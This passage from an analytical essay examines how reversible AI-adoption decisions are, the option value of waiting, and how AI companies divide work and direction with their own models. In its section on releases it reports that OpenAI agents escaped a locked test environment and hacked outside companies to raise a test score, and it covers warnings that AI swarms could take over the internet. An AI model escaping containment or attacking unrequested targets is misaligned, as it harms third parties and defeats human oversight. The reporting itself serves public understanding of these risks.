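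The strongest evidence against hurrying comes from business results. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, report a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries. The share who said that AI had any effect on their organisation's operating profit was flat at 37%, while the share of large organisations that were scaling up AI agents rose from 27% to 40%. Business Today's *Seven in ten CEOs say AI is already changing their core business* (2026) reports that 49% of chief executives in an earlier IBM survey expected generative AI to be their main source of growth by 2026, but only 10% now say that advanced AI is mainly driving growth.

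These findings are compatible with Todd's. People underestimated how capable the models would become and overestimated how quickly firms would profit from them. Eight in ten McKinsey respondents said that AI had made them personally more productive, which may help explain the gap between capability and profit. A designer at the greenhouse firm who finishes a drawing in half the time doesn't raise profit unless the firm sells more systems or needs fewer hours.

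Adopting AI can still be the right decision for a firm whose profits stay flat. If two heating firms both cut the cost of a quotation and then compete on price, growers get cheaper heating and neither firm earns more, but a firm that had refused to adopt might have lost its customers. Similarly, in the prisoner's dilemma, both firms rush and gain nothing, but each would have done worse by waiting while the other rushed. McKinsey's 37% could therefore mean that AI often has little effect on a business, that the benefits take longer to arrive, or that competition has led firms to pass them on to customers.

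To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare similar firms in the same market that adopted at different times for reasons unrelated to their prospects, such as a supplier offering a system in one region a year before another. If the firms that had to wait lost customers, the pressure to keep up was real. If they did just as well and paid less for a better system, many of the earlier adopters had no need to hurry.

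## How reversible the resulting choices are

A firm that adopts AI because its rivals have done so may lose little if it can easily reverse the decision. Reversibility depends on how much money and time an organisation would need to return to its earlier position, and on how much knowledge it has lost. A choice can be easy to undo in one of these respects and hard in another.

Suppose the greenhouse-heating firm buys the AI quotation system and regrets it a year later. Cancelling the contract takes a month and costs €5,000. But if the designers who used to prepare quotations have left, the firm needs nine months to hire and train new ones. Some of what the old designers knew, such as which growers have pipes that aren't on any drawing, may be lost for good. The firm could truthfully tell its board that it can cancel at any time, even if it can no longer return to its old way of preparing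 quotations.

### What waiting is worth

The usual rule is to make an investment if its expected value exceeds its cost. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explained in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) why this rule can fail. If a firm is uncertain of the outcome, can postpone the decision and could not get all its money back, then investing now gives up the chance to learn more first. That chance has a value, called the option value.

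Suppose a project costs 100 and will be worth either 150 or 70, with equal odds. The firm will know which in a year.

- Investing now is worth (150 + 70)/2 − 100 = 10 on average.
- Waiting is worth (50 + 0)/2 = 25 on average, because the firm then invests only in the good case, where it gains 50.

The usual rule would approve the project, although waiting is worth 15 more. (The sums leave out any profit that the firm misses during the year.)

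Waiting is less attractive if a rival might take the opportunity first. If the probability of that is q, waiting is worth 25(1 − q), which is more than the 10 from investing now only if q is below 0.6. If the firm could abandon a bad project and recover 90 of the 100 it spent, investing now would be worth (150 + 90)/2 − 100 = 20, and waiting would be better only if q were below 0.2.

| What the firm gets back in the bad case | Value of investing now | Waiting is better if the rival's chance is below |
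|---|---|---|
| 70 (it keeps the project) | 10 | 60% |
| 80 | 15 | 40% |
| 90 | 20 | 20% |
| 100 | 25 | 0% |

A firm that can fully undo a choice has no reason to wait, because it can find out by trying. Rushing an irreversible choice is justified only if the opportunity is likely to disappear, and the urgency a firm feels because of its competitors is poor evidence of that.

A firm can also misjudge how much it would recover. Suppose the rival's chance is 40%, so that waiting is worth 15. A firm that expects to get back 90 thinks investing now is worth 20, so it invests. If it would get back only 70, investing is worth 10 and it should have waited. This mistake is easy to make with AI, because using a system can gradually remove what the firm would need to manage without it.

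### Staff who have left

In early 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began recruiting people again. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision faster. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The staff's union objected that call numbers were rising, and in August the bank apologised and offered to let the 45 people stay.

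These reversals were relatively easy. The bank acted within weeks, when most of the people it needed were still available. Klarna only partly reversed its decision, keeping its assistant and adding people alongside it. New customer-service staff can also learn much of the job fairly quickly, whereas Ford needed veteran engineers when its quality systems disappointed. A firm whose specialists have retired or joined a competitor may be unable to bring them back.

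A firm can keep a staffing decision reversible by paying its old staff through a trial. Suppose the greenhouse firm could dismiss two designers as soon as the quotation system arrives, or keep them for six months and then decide. Keeping them costs €60,000 in wages. If the firm dismisses them and the system then fails, it loses €80,000 in avoidable severance, €60,000 on replacements and, say, €200,000 in lost orders, or €340,000 in total. Keeping the designers is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 60/340, or about 18%. A firm that has never run the system on its own orders would struggle to be sure that the chance is lower.

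Giving up on AI projects seems to be fairly common. *AI Rollback* (2026), an article by the Indian news agency ANI, describes a survey by CambrianEdge.ai, an AI vendor, of 775 professionals at 104 organisations. The survey found that 18% of the organisations, or about 19, had rolled back or abandoned AI initiatives. The vendor's explanation is that firms lacked the right systems for people and AI to work together, which favours its own business. Each rollback shows that an organisation was able to stop, but the count leaves out any that wanted to stop and couldn't, so the figure is ambiguous evidence about reversibility.

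### Skills that fade with disuse

People who stay may still lose the ability to work without AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2025 study from Poland that looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these examinations before they began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without randomising anyone, so a change in the patients could explain part of the fall.

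A Norwegian trial came closer to testing whether such a loss is reversible. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then after it was removed. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

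| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was detectably better or worse after AI than before it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegians had stopped. The loss of skill may therefore disappear once people practise unaided again. If so, a hospital could switch AI off and eventually regain its old performance. It would still perform poorly for the first few months, because its doctors would be at their weakest when the AI stopped.

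The Norwegian result offers only limited reassurance. The less experienced doctors' third phase came on average 17 months after their first, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss of skill. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. Their results are also compatible with a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp, compared with a Polish fall of about 27% on a slightly different measure.

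Doctors who perform several colonoscopies a week can get back into practice quickly. A board might make two or three strategic decisions in five years, so if directors did lose the habit of framing their own questions, they would have few chances to recover it. This comparison is an inference from how often each group practises, and neither colonoscopy study tested it.

### Losing a model overnight

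A firm can also become dependent on a supplier, and in June 2026 many firms lost access to AI models without warning. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21pm on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. To comply, Anthropic disabled both for all its customers, though its other models stayed available. The US Commerce Department lifted the restrictions less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), and the models returned on 1 July.

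No contract with Anthropic could have prevented this, because Anthropic had no choice either. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the order a standardless letter based on contested technical facts in Lawfare that month. A customer therefore had little basis for predicting it.

Customers do not seem to have left Anthropic. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that 43.5% of American businesses in Ramp's index paid Anthropic in July, up 1.1 percentage points from June. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, also from Ramp, puts the share at 43.8% in August. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*, a press article from later that summer, reports that Anthropic's revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the government's decision, but had since recovered.

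These figures fit several explanations. Customers may have thought the risk was small, or they may have wanted to leave and found it too hard. Ramp counts a business as an Anthropic customer if it pays for any subscription or use, so a firm that kept paying Anthropic but added a second supplier as insurance would look the same as one that did nothing.

The withdrawal was also a mild test of dependence, much easier than losing every Anthropic model after three years of use would be. Stan (2026) notes in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that it came three days after the models' launch. Hardly any firm could have reorganised its work around them by then, and most could go back to what they had used the week before. Even two months after the launch, Fable 5 accounted for only 11% of corporate spending on Anthropic, according to Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached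 an inflection point* (2026).

Some large firms had prepared for that possibility. In Reuters' *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*, executives from Siemens, Renault, Orange and ChapsVision said they already used a mix of American, Chinese and European models. But having several suppliers doesn't guarantee that a firm can switch between them. In exchange4media's *Anthropic restrictions expose a new risk*, Siddhant Sethi of the marketing agency White Rivers Media described most companies as "model-polygamous, not model-portable". If the greenhouse firm uses one model for quotations and another for emails, it has two suppliers but no substitute for the model that writes its quotations.

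Switching to a substitute model takes preparation, because instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another. The National CIO Review (2026) advised technology executives to avoid tying their most crucial work to any particular model, and to choose the fallback for each task themselves. Anthropic's automatic fallback moved users to its less advanced models, which might be fine for summarising emails but not for designing a heating system.

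Being able to switch also costs money. In a news report on the site of the stock exchange operator Euronext, Capgemini's chief operating officer, Karine Brunet, said that European cloud alternatives carry premiums of up to 40%. A firm that spends €100,000 a year on cloud services would therefore pay up to €40,000 extra. This would be worthwhile if, for example, it removed an 8% annual chance of losing €500,000. Few firms can estimate such a chance with any confidence, but the events of June 2026 showed that it isn't zero.

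### Work and reasoning that nobody can take over

A firm can keep its staff, their skills and a choice of suppliers and still be unable to return to working without AI, because it now has more work than its staff can do alone. Suppose five designers used to prepare 20 quotations a week, and the firm now sends out 100 with AI. If the system stops, the designers can still prepare 20, but the firm would have to hire 20 more designers or turn away four in five customers. Customers would also now expect an answer within a day.

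In CambrianEdge's survey, 62% of organisations had no defined process for passing AI-generated work to human reviewers. Reviewing work is easier than doing it, so an organisation that hasn't decided who reviews the AI's output probably hasn't decided who would take over the AI's work for a month either.

Losing the reasoning behind a decision is a subtler obstacle to reversing it, and it affects AI-assisted decisions on any subject. A director who never understood the case for Morocco can't tell when it no longer holds, so the firm may withdraw too late. Asking a model again may not help, because by then the firm will probably be using a newer version. If that version recommends leaving, the committee can't easily tell whether conditions in Morocco have changed or only the model has.

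Saving the original conversation would help, but it may not contain the real reasons for the choice. In trials by Romasanta and colleagues, the order of the options swayed ChatGPT's advice, but a model is unlikely to list that order among its arguments. The conversation also can't show why the directors agreed. A year later, a committee could check its position by asking each director, without consulting the file, what would make them pull out. If the answers are vague, the firm is likely to stay too long, and the amount it can recover usually shrinks as it waits.

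### When AI makes a choice easier to undo

AI can also make some previously permanent choices reversible. The most detailed example is Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs that developers download more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, began writing it in 2021 in the programming language Zig. Programmers using Zig have to release memory by hand, and the Bun team kept finding crashes and memory leaks as a result. The language Rust prevents many of these errors automatically, but switching to it would have meant rewriting 535,496 lines of code.

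Sumner (2026) writes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that, until very recently, choosing a programming language was "a one-way decision" for a project like Bun. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to translate it into Rust, and could not have fixed bugs or added features in that time, so the team would never have done it. In May 2026, Sumner did it in 11 days with an early version of Claude Fable 5, running up to 64 copies at once. One copy translated each piece of code and two others looked for reasons the translation was wrong. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices.

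The saving in time was proportionally larger than the saving in money. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, the manual version would have cost about $750,000, four to five times as much as the AI, and taken more than thirty times as long.

Speed matters especially for rewrites because the old program keeps changing while people translate it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes a typical case. A team expects to need nine months, but by then its colleagues have added features that will take another six to translate. If each round creates two thirds as much work again, the total is

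9 + 6 + 4 + 2.7 + … = 9/(1 − 2/3) = 27 months

Now suppose AI translates thirty times as fast while colleagues add features at the old pace. Nine months of translation then takes nine days. During each round, colleagues add only about 2% as much work as that round completes, so the total is just over nine days.

AI also let Sumner put off the commitment. After six days, with 99.8% of the tests passing, Sumner wrote that there was a "very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely", as devtake's *Jarred Sumner rewrote 960,000 lines of Bun from Zig to Rust* reported at the time. (Sumner's lower line count excludes comments.) Sumner could learn whether the project was in the good or the bad case of the earlier example for a small part of the full cost. A team working by hand would have spent most of a year before it knew.

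The new version corrected 128 bugs in the old one and introduced 19 known faults, which the team has fixed. Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, has run on it since June. Willison (2026), an independent developer, examined a copy of Claude Code and found convincing evidence of this. His outside check is useful because Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model.

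Bun was unusually easy to translate. Its tests make more than a million automatic checks, and because they are written in a third language, the team could run the same tests on the old and new versions. Sumner also had Claude translate the code almost line by line so that people who understood the old program would understand the new one, which protected knowledge that firms often lose when they change systems.

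Few strategic choices have tests like these. AI might well rewrite the greenhouse firm's quotation software to work with a different supplier, which would reduce the firm's dependence on the first. It could not end the lease on a warehouse in Morocco or persuade two dismissed designers to return. AI makes reversal easier mainly where the change is digital and someone can check the result. Adoption decisions often involve both software changes of this kind and staffing changes, where AI helps less.

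### Whether AI advice leads to less reversible choices

Almost all this evidence concerns decisions to adopt AI, and in the Bun rewrite, AI carried out a change that a person had chosen. None of it compares how reversible people's choices are with and without AI advice. There are reasons to expect a difference in either direction.

Confidence could make choices less reversible by leading people to commit too early. In the earlier example, a project costs 100 and returns 150 in the good case or 70 in the bad case, and there is a 40% chance that a rival takes it during the wait. A manager who correctly believes that the two cases are equally likely expects 10 from investing now and 15 from waiting, and so waits. If AI advice makes the manager believe that the good case has a 65% chance, although it is still 50%, the manager expects 0.65 × 150 + 0.35 × 70 − 100 = 22 from investing and 0.6 ×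 0.65 × 50 = 19.5 from waiting, and invests too early. If the firm could recover 90 in the bad case, investing now would have been right anyway and the overconfidence would have done no harm, which suggests that overconfidence does the most harm when a choice is hard to undo.

Faster analysis could have the opposite effect by making waiting less risky. If the rival has a 5% chance of taking the opportunity in any month, its chance of doing so within a year is 46%, and waiting a year is worth 13.5. If AI helps the firm learn the same things in three months, the rival's chance falls to 14% and waiting is worth 21.4, more than investing now would be worth even with 90 recoverable. This applies only to what analysis can reveal. If the firm can learn about Moroccan growers only by selling to them for a year, faster analysis does not make waiting more valuable.

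Models can also suggest more reversible versions of a plan. In Capgemini's illustration of a new-market decision, the executive ended up with a phased launch, which commits less at the start. Whether people ask for such versions and keep them in the final plan is an empirical question.

Researchers could find out whether AI affects how reversible managers' plans are much sooner than they could find out whether the plans succeeded. They would give similar managers the same case, with and without AI, and record how much money each plan commits in the first year, how much of that the firm could recover, and whether the plan includes a condition for withdrawing. An easy first step would be to score the plans from Camuffo and colleagues' experiment for reversibility.

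## How AI companies decide with their own models

Sumner rewrote Bun at Anthropic, using a model that customers could not yet buy. Staff at AI companies get the strongest models first, so how they divide decisions with those models may be an early sign of what other firms will do. AI companies also compete unusually hard with one another, and Anthropic has published a lot about how its staff work.

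AI companies are not typical firms, however. Anthropic sells the tool it describes, and its staff know that tool better than most customers do. Much of their work is also software, which they can test within minutes, whereas a committee choosing between Poland and Morocco cannot quickly test its decision.

For human agency, the important distinction is between execution and direction. Execution means writing code or running experiments towards a goal somebody has set. Direction means choosing what to research, how much to invest and when to release a model. Most of the published evidence is about execution.

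### What Anthropic's staff hand over

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 transcripts from Claude Code. On average, staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive with it. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work.

Staff mainly delegated tasks that were boring, self-contained or easy to check. They kept strategic thinking for themselves, along with design decisions that depended on "taste" or on knowing the organisation. The study therefore measures execution in some detail, but its only evidence on direction is what staff said they kept. Respondents were not anonymous, and their employer was asking them about its main product. About half had responded to a general invitation, which probably attracted people with strong views on Claude.

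Staff were already delegating more to Claude. Between February and August 2025, the share of transcripts that involved designing or planning code rose from 1% to 10%, and the average number of human messages per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1. One engineer compared the change to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute, taking any detour it suggested because they assumed the app had checked every option. Trusting the app is often sensible, but the driver no longer has their own reason for choosing the route. Some staff feared losing the coding skills they needed to supervise Claude, and a few deliberately solved some problems without it.

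### From running experiments to steering them

Nine months after that survey, Claude was doing far more of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) puts the share at over 90% in September. Part of the increase between May and September may come from a change in what Anthropic counts, because its leaders were already estimating 90% or more before June by including scripts and experimental code.

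According to the June report, people still supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. In one project, AI agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

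Anthropic also tested whether Claude could steer an investigation. It picked 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher was about to take a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026.

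These were all moments when the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both figures hold for Mythos Preview, the judge would prefer its suggestions on most decisions only if more than about 68% of the researcher's decisions were poor. The test is better evidence that models are improving than that researchers should follow their suggestions.

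The table sets out what the two studies report about Claude's part in different decisions.

| Decision | What Anthropic reports |
|---|---|
| How to write code for a given goal | Claude writes most of it and also reviews every change |
| Which experiments to run on a given problem | Agents chose them all in one project |
| What to try next in an investigation | Claude's suggestions are improving, but nobody measured how often researchers follow them |
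| Which problem to work on | People chose it in that project, and staff say they usually do |
| When to release a model, or how much to invest | Nothing |

When AI speeds up execution, people can come under pressure to make their remaining decisions faster. Suppose a research project takes one week to decide what to do and nine weeks to do it. If Claude does the nine weeks' work ten times as fast, the project takes 1.9 weeks, and deciding takes more than half of that time. A company in a race will then want to shorten the deciding. In an early form of this problem, Anthropic reports that people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it and that staff have far more new ideas than they can pursue. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". If staff asked Claude to rank their ideas, they would also hand it part of the choice of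 direction.

Neither study covers OpenAI or Google DeepMind. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of their competitor Anthropic, writes that AI now produces most of the code at major AI companies. This claim, too, is about execution rather than decisions. Surveys of staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind would show whether they keep the same decisions for themselves.

### Releases and investments

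No public source appears to show how much a model's advice has influenced any AI company's decision to release a model or make an investment. Executives may well consult their own companies' models about these decisions, and they would have good commercial reasons to keep the conversations private, so the lack of evidence does not suggest that the models have little influence.

The public record does show other influences on direction. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training. A month earlier, a government order had led Anthropic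 to withdraw two models it had already released. Both were major changes of direction, and a model's behaviour prompted the pause at OpenAI, but neither change is known to have involved a model's advice.

Models can also affect such decisions indirectly, by producing the evidence that people rely on. Anthropic used Claude to judge whether Claude had completed its coding tasks and whether its research suggestions were better than a person's. Anthropic found the 20% figure by checking the judge of research suggestions for bias. An executive who read only the 64% figure might reasonably have concluded that Claude was ready to direct research.

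A company could fill part of the gap by publishing the record of one past release, including what executives thought before they consulted a model, what they asked it and what they then decided. Readers would learn more about human agency from such a record than from another count of lines of code.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should hand decisions to AI once it is much better at making them. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that some Anthropic employees agreed that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems (AI far more capable than people). Mills cites unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, so it is hard to tell how widespread the view is. An Anthropic spokesperson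 replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Supporters of handing authority to AI argue that if it can be shown to prevent deaths better than any person, insisting on a human decision leads to avoidable deaths. They compare this to letting self-driving cars replace human drivers once there is statistical evidence that the cars are safer. Critics answer that each such step makes the next one easier, until people have given up control altogether.

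Amodei's earlier remarks partly support both sides' view of him. In a February interview, he said that in life-critical and safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to the humans on them. But he has also said that there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

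Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future". He also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", according to the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to give up their free will. He said that AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination. In his view, the reporting had confused AI governing society, which he opposes, with AI completing a specific task from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He considers such automation clearly desirable in many cases, but would limit it where it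 threatens severe job losses or lets AI build its successors without adequate supervision. Axios stood by its report.

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". All three men help lead competing companies, and Anthropic had gone public only the week before, so each had a commercial reason to sound reassuring. Comparing what each company's agents can do without a person's approval would be a better test than comparing the executives' statements.

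Amodei's distinction works well at the extremes but leaves out most decisions that organisations make. Choosing which diseases to research, which staff to dismiss or when to release a model is neither governing society nor completing a task. Leading research projects, which he predicted AI would do, also falls between the two. Even a single task can involve choices of direction. An AI system that designs a cancer drug has to trade effectiveness against side effects, and if nobody has told it which side effects are acceptable, it decides that too.

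The three leaders were also mostly discussing a handover that somebody would choose to make. In Aghion and Tirole's model, real authority moves to a well-informed adviser without that choice, because the boss gradually stops investigating. A company could undergo a handover this way even if it sincerely rejected the idea. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears something similar on a larger scale, where people can no longer understand the financial and political systems around them.

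### Calls to slow down

People inside AI companies also say that competition limits their control over direction. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of leading AI companies, appeared on 28 July. An early version had 1,171 signatures, and Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories include Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The statement's signatories warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They say each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Their one request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination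 to pace automated research* points out that they are asking for a way to slow development, not for a halt, and that they disagree among themselves about much else.

Such a statement is easy to sign because it commits no company to anything. Still, it is striking that people with formal authority over research say they cannot safely use that authority alone. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who gave up his equity to leave Anthropic in September, put it more bluntly: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners" (quoted in Mills 2026, *Scoop*).

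Days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities for two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. He also cited the Hugging Face incident, in which agents had attacked targets that nobody asked them to attack, and feared that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He defined pacing as taking enough time to make each model safe and having outsiders confirm it, while training continues.

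Amodei proposed that

- every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult
- democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, letting evaluators in. This doesn't slow anything by itself, but it could let a company prove that it has slowed down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) added an outline for legislation that includes speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Amodei also acknowledged a tension in Anthropic's strategy. Being the leading company gives it more influence over how others behave, but it also speeds up the whole field.

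### Objections to slowing down

The most common objection is that a company that slows down will let a less careful one overtake it. Anthropic partly agrees. In its June report, it argues that a pause by one company would change who leads without giving society the wider deliberation it needs. It also says it would expect to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Amodei still regards stopping AI development altogether as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might get ahead and patients would wait longer for cures.

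Other critics, cited in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of the companies that already lead. That would depend on the rules. A limit on the most advanced models would restrict the leaders first, while expensive paperwork for every developer would favour them. On the day the employees' statement appeared, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against a future controlled by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Wide access might spread power, but it wouldn't give anyone more time to make the models safe.

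McManus's case for speeding up, which Lichtenberg presents, excludes the leading laboratories, so it is compatible with these calls. A heating firm could adopt existing models faster while AI companies spent longer on new ones.

Fudenberg and Koh examine when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, safety research advances at a steady speed, and if either company's AI gets ahead of it, both risk a disaster that ends their profits for good. Suppose each company's profit grows by 20% a year if both race, and by 10% if both keep pace with safety research, which advances half as fast as AI does in a race. In the simplest version, the risk is constant once AI is ahead. A yearly risk of disaster reduces the value of future profits just as slower growth does, so the companies do better by racing if the risk is below about 10%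 a year.

In the model, the companies tolerate a 10% yearly risk of disaster, which would alarm almost anyone else, because they consider only their own lost profits. They would slow down at a lower risk if they also cared about harm to other people. In the main version of the model, racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, and it is no longer stable when the risk is high. In between, racing and slowing down can both be stable, so the outcome depends largely on what each company expects the other to do, as in the stag hunt between the two heating firms.

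Slowing down is harder to sustain when two rival companies can hide their progress from each other. The longer a company can use a new model internally before releasing it, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds. AI companies already use their strongest models internally first, and those models now do much of the work of building the next ones. Evaluators inside both companies could help, but only if each company learns enough from them to trust that the other has not secretly sped up.

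## Ways to keep people in charge of the decision

A heating firm can control how its own committee uses AI models, though not how fast AI companies improve them. The table lists seven measures and the part of human agency each mainly protects. The costs are rough guesses for the hypothetical greenhouse-heating firm.

| Measure | What it mainly protects | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the frame and a first judgement before consulting AI | Setting the question | Half an hour per director |
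| Ask for rival frames and the strongest case against the favourite | Setting the question | An afternoon of reading and a few phone calls |
| Use several models or repeated runs | Having one's own reasons | Less than an hour |
| Let the tool give no advice when it is unsure | Having one's own reasons | Some good advice |
| Record who proposed what | Having one's own reasons, and knowing when they fail | Clerical time and some legal exposure |
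| Sort decisions by reversibility | Undoing the choice | Slower decisions on permanent commitments |
| Set a date and a condition for review | Undoing the choice | One meeting and some false alarms |

### Writing before asking

Before anyone consults the model, each member of the committee writes down what the problem is, what they would do about it and what would change their mind. At the greenhouse firm, the chief executive writes that the firm needs to enter a new country. The finance director thinks growers are postponing purchases, and the head of service thinks they are leaving because repairs take too long. The committee now has three views of the problem before it sees the model's, and someone would have to argue against the repair explanation to dismiss it.

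Psychologists have tested related measures on tasks with known answers. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, review experiments that delayed the AI's advice or made people decide before seeing it. Making people think a problem through before their final decision has reduced over-reliance. Showing them the AI's explanation doesn't reduce over-reliance, and can increase their trust in wrong answers.

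A written judgement can also make people stubborn. A director who has written "Poland" may feel obliged to defend it, so the note should include what would change the director's mind. Writing first also does not stop people from becoming more confident, since the managers in Camuffo and colleagues' experiment wrote their plans before using AI and still felt surer afterwards.

### Rival frames and the case against

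The committee then asks the model for several explanations of the flat sales. In the World Economic Forum essay, Dobra-Kiel recommends treating the first plausible frame as a hypothesis, which means working out what it predicts. If the Dutch market is saturated, competitors' sales should be flat too. The finance director phones the trade association and learns that competitors' sales grew by 6%. The firm is therefore losing customers, and the committee adds repairs to the agenda alongside Morocco.

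Once the committee has a favourite option, it asks the model for the strongest case against that option without revealing its preference, because the answer may otherwise be biased towards what the committee wants to hear. For example, it could write, "We entered Morocco and closed the warehouse after two years. Explain what went wrong." Evans's experiments with AI systems that argue against each other give some support for this approach, but they concerned judging facts. The reply is also useful only if the committee follows it up. If one explanation is that the distributor was overstretched, somebody has to ask the distributor's other suppliers.

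### Several models and repeated runs

The firm can ask three models the same question twice, reversing the order of the options the second time. If a recommendation changes with the order, the committee knows not to rely on it.

Agreement between models is harder to interpret than disagreement. Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would be right 98% of the time when all three agreed. But if they gave one shared answer half of the time, because they learned from the same business writing, and answered independently otherwise, they would be right only 86% of the time when they agreed. That is a small improvement on asking one model, though people would feel they had three separate opinions.

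A firm could also warn its directors about biases the models share, such as their tendency to recommend differentiation over low cost. Gao and colleagues tested a similar warning on 149 people in India and the United States, who used AI suggestions to write short texts on subjects such as their favourite food. Some first saw a chart of values attributed to the AI. On average, the AI wrote about 20% less of their final texts than of those by people who saw no chart. But most of the suggestions had nothing to do with the values in the chart, so the warning seems to have made people warier in general and may not have helped them spot biased suggestions.

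### A tool that sometimes gives no advice

A model could protect directors' judgement by declining to answer when it has little to go on. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment on how people respond to such a model (*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, October 2026). They analysed data from 455 people, who each made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Every decision had two good options and two or three poor ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had been right.

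One group received advice on all eight decisions. The other group's AI displayed "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions, and the instructions explained that it advised only when its input was likely to help. In the last two decisions, the AI always recommended a good option that differed from the participant's own choice. The table shows how often people switched to that option.

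| | AI always advised | AI sometimes gave no advice |
|---|---|---|
| The 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| The other 340 people | 73.4% | 68.1% |

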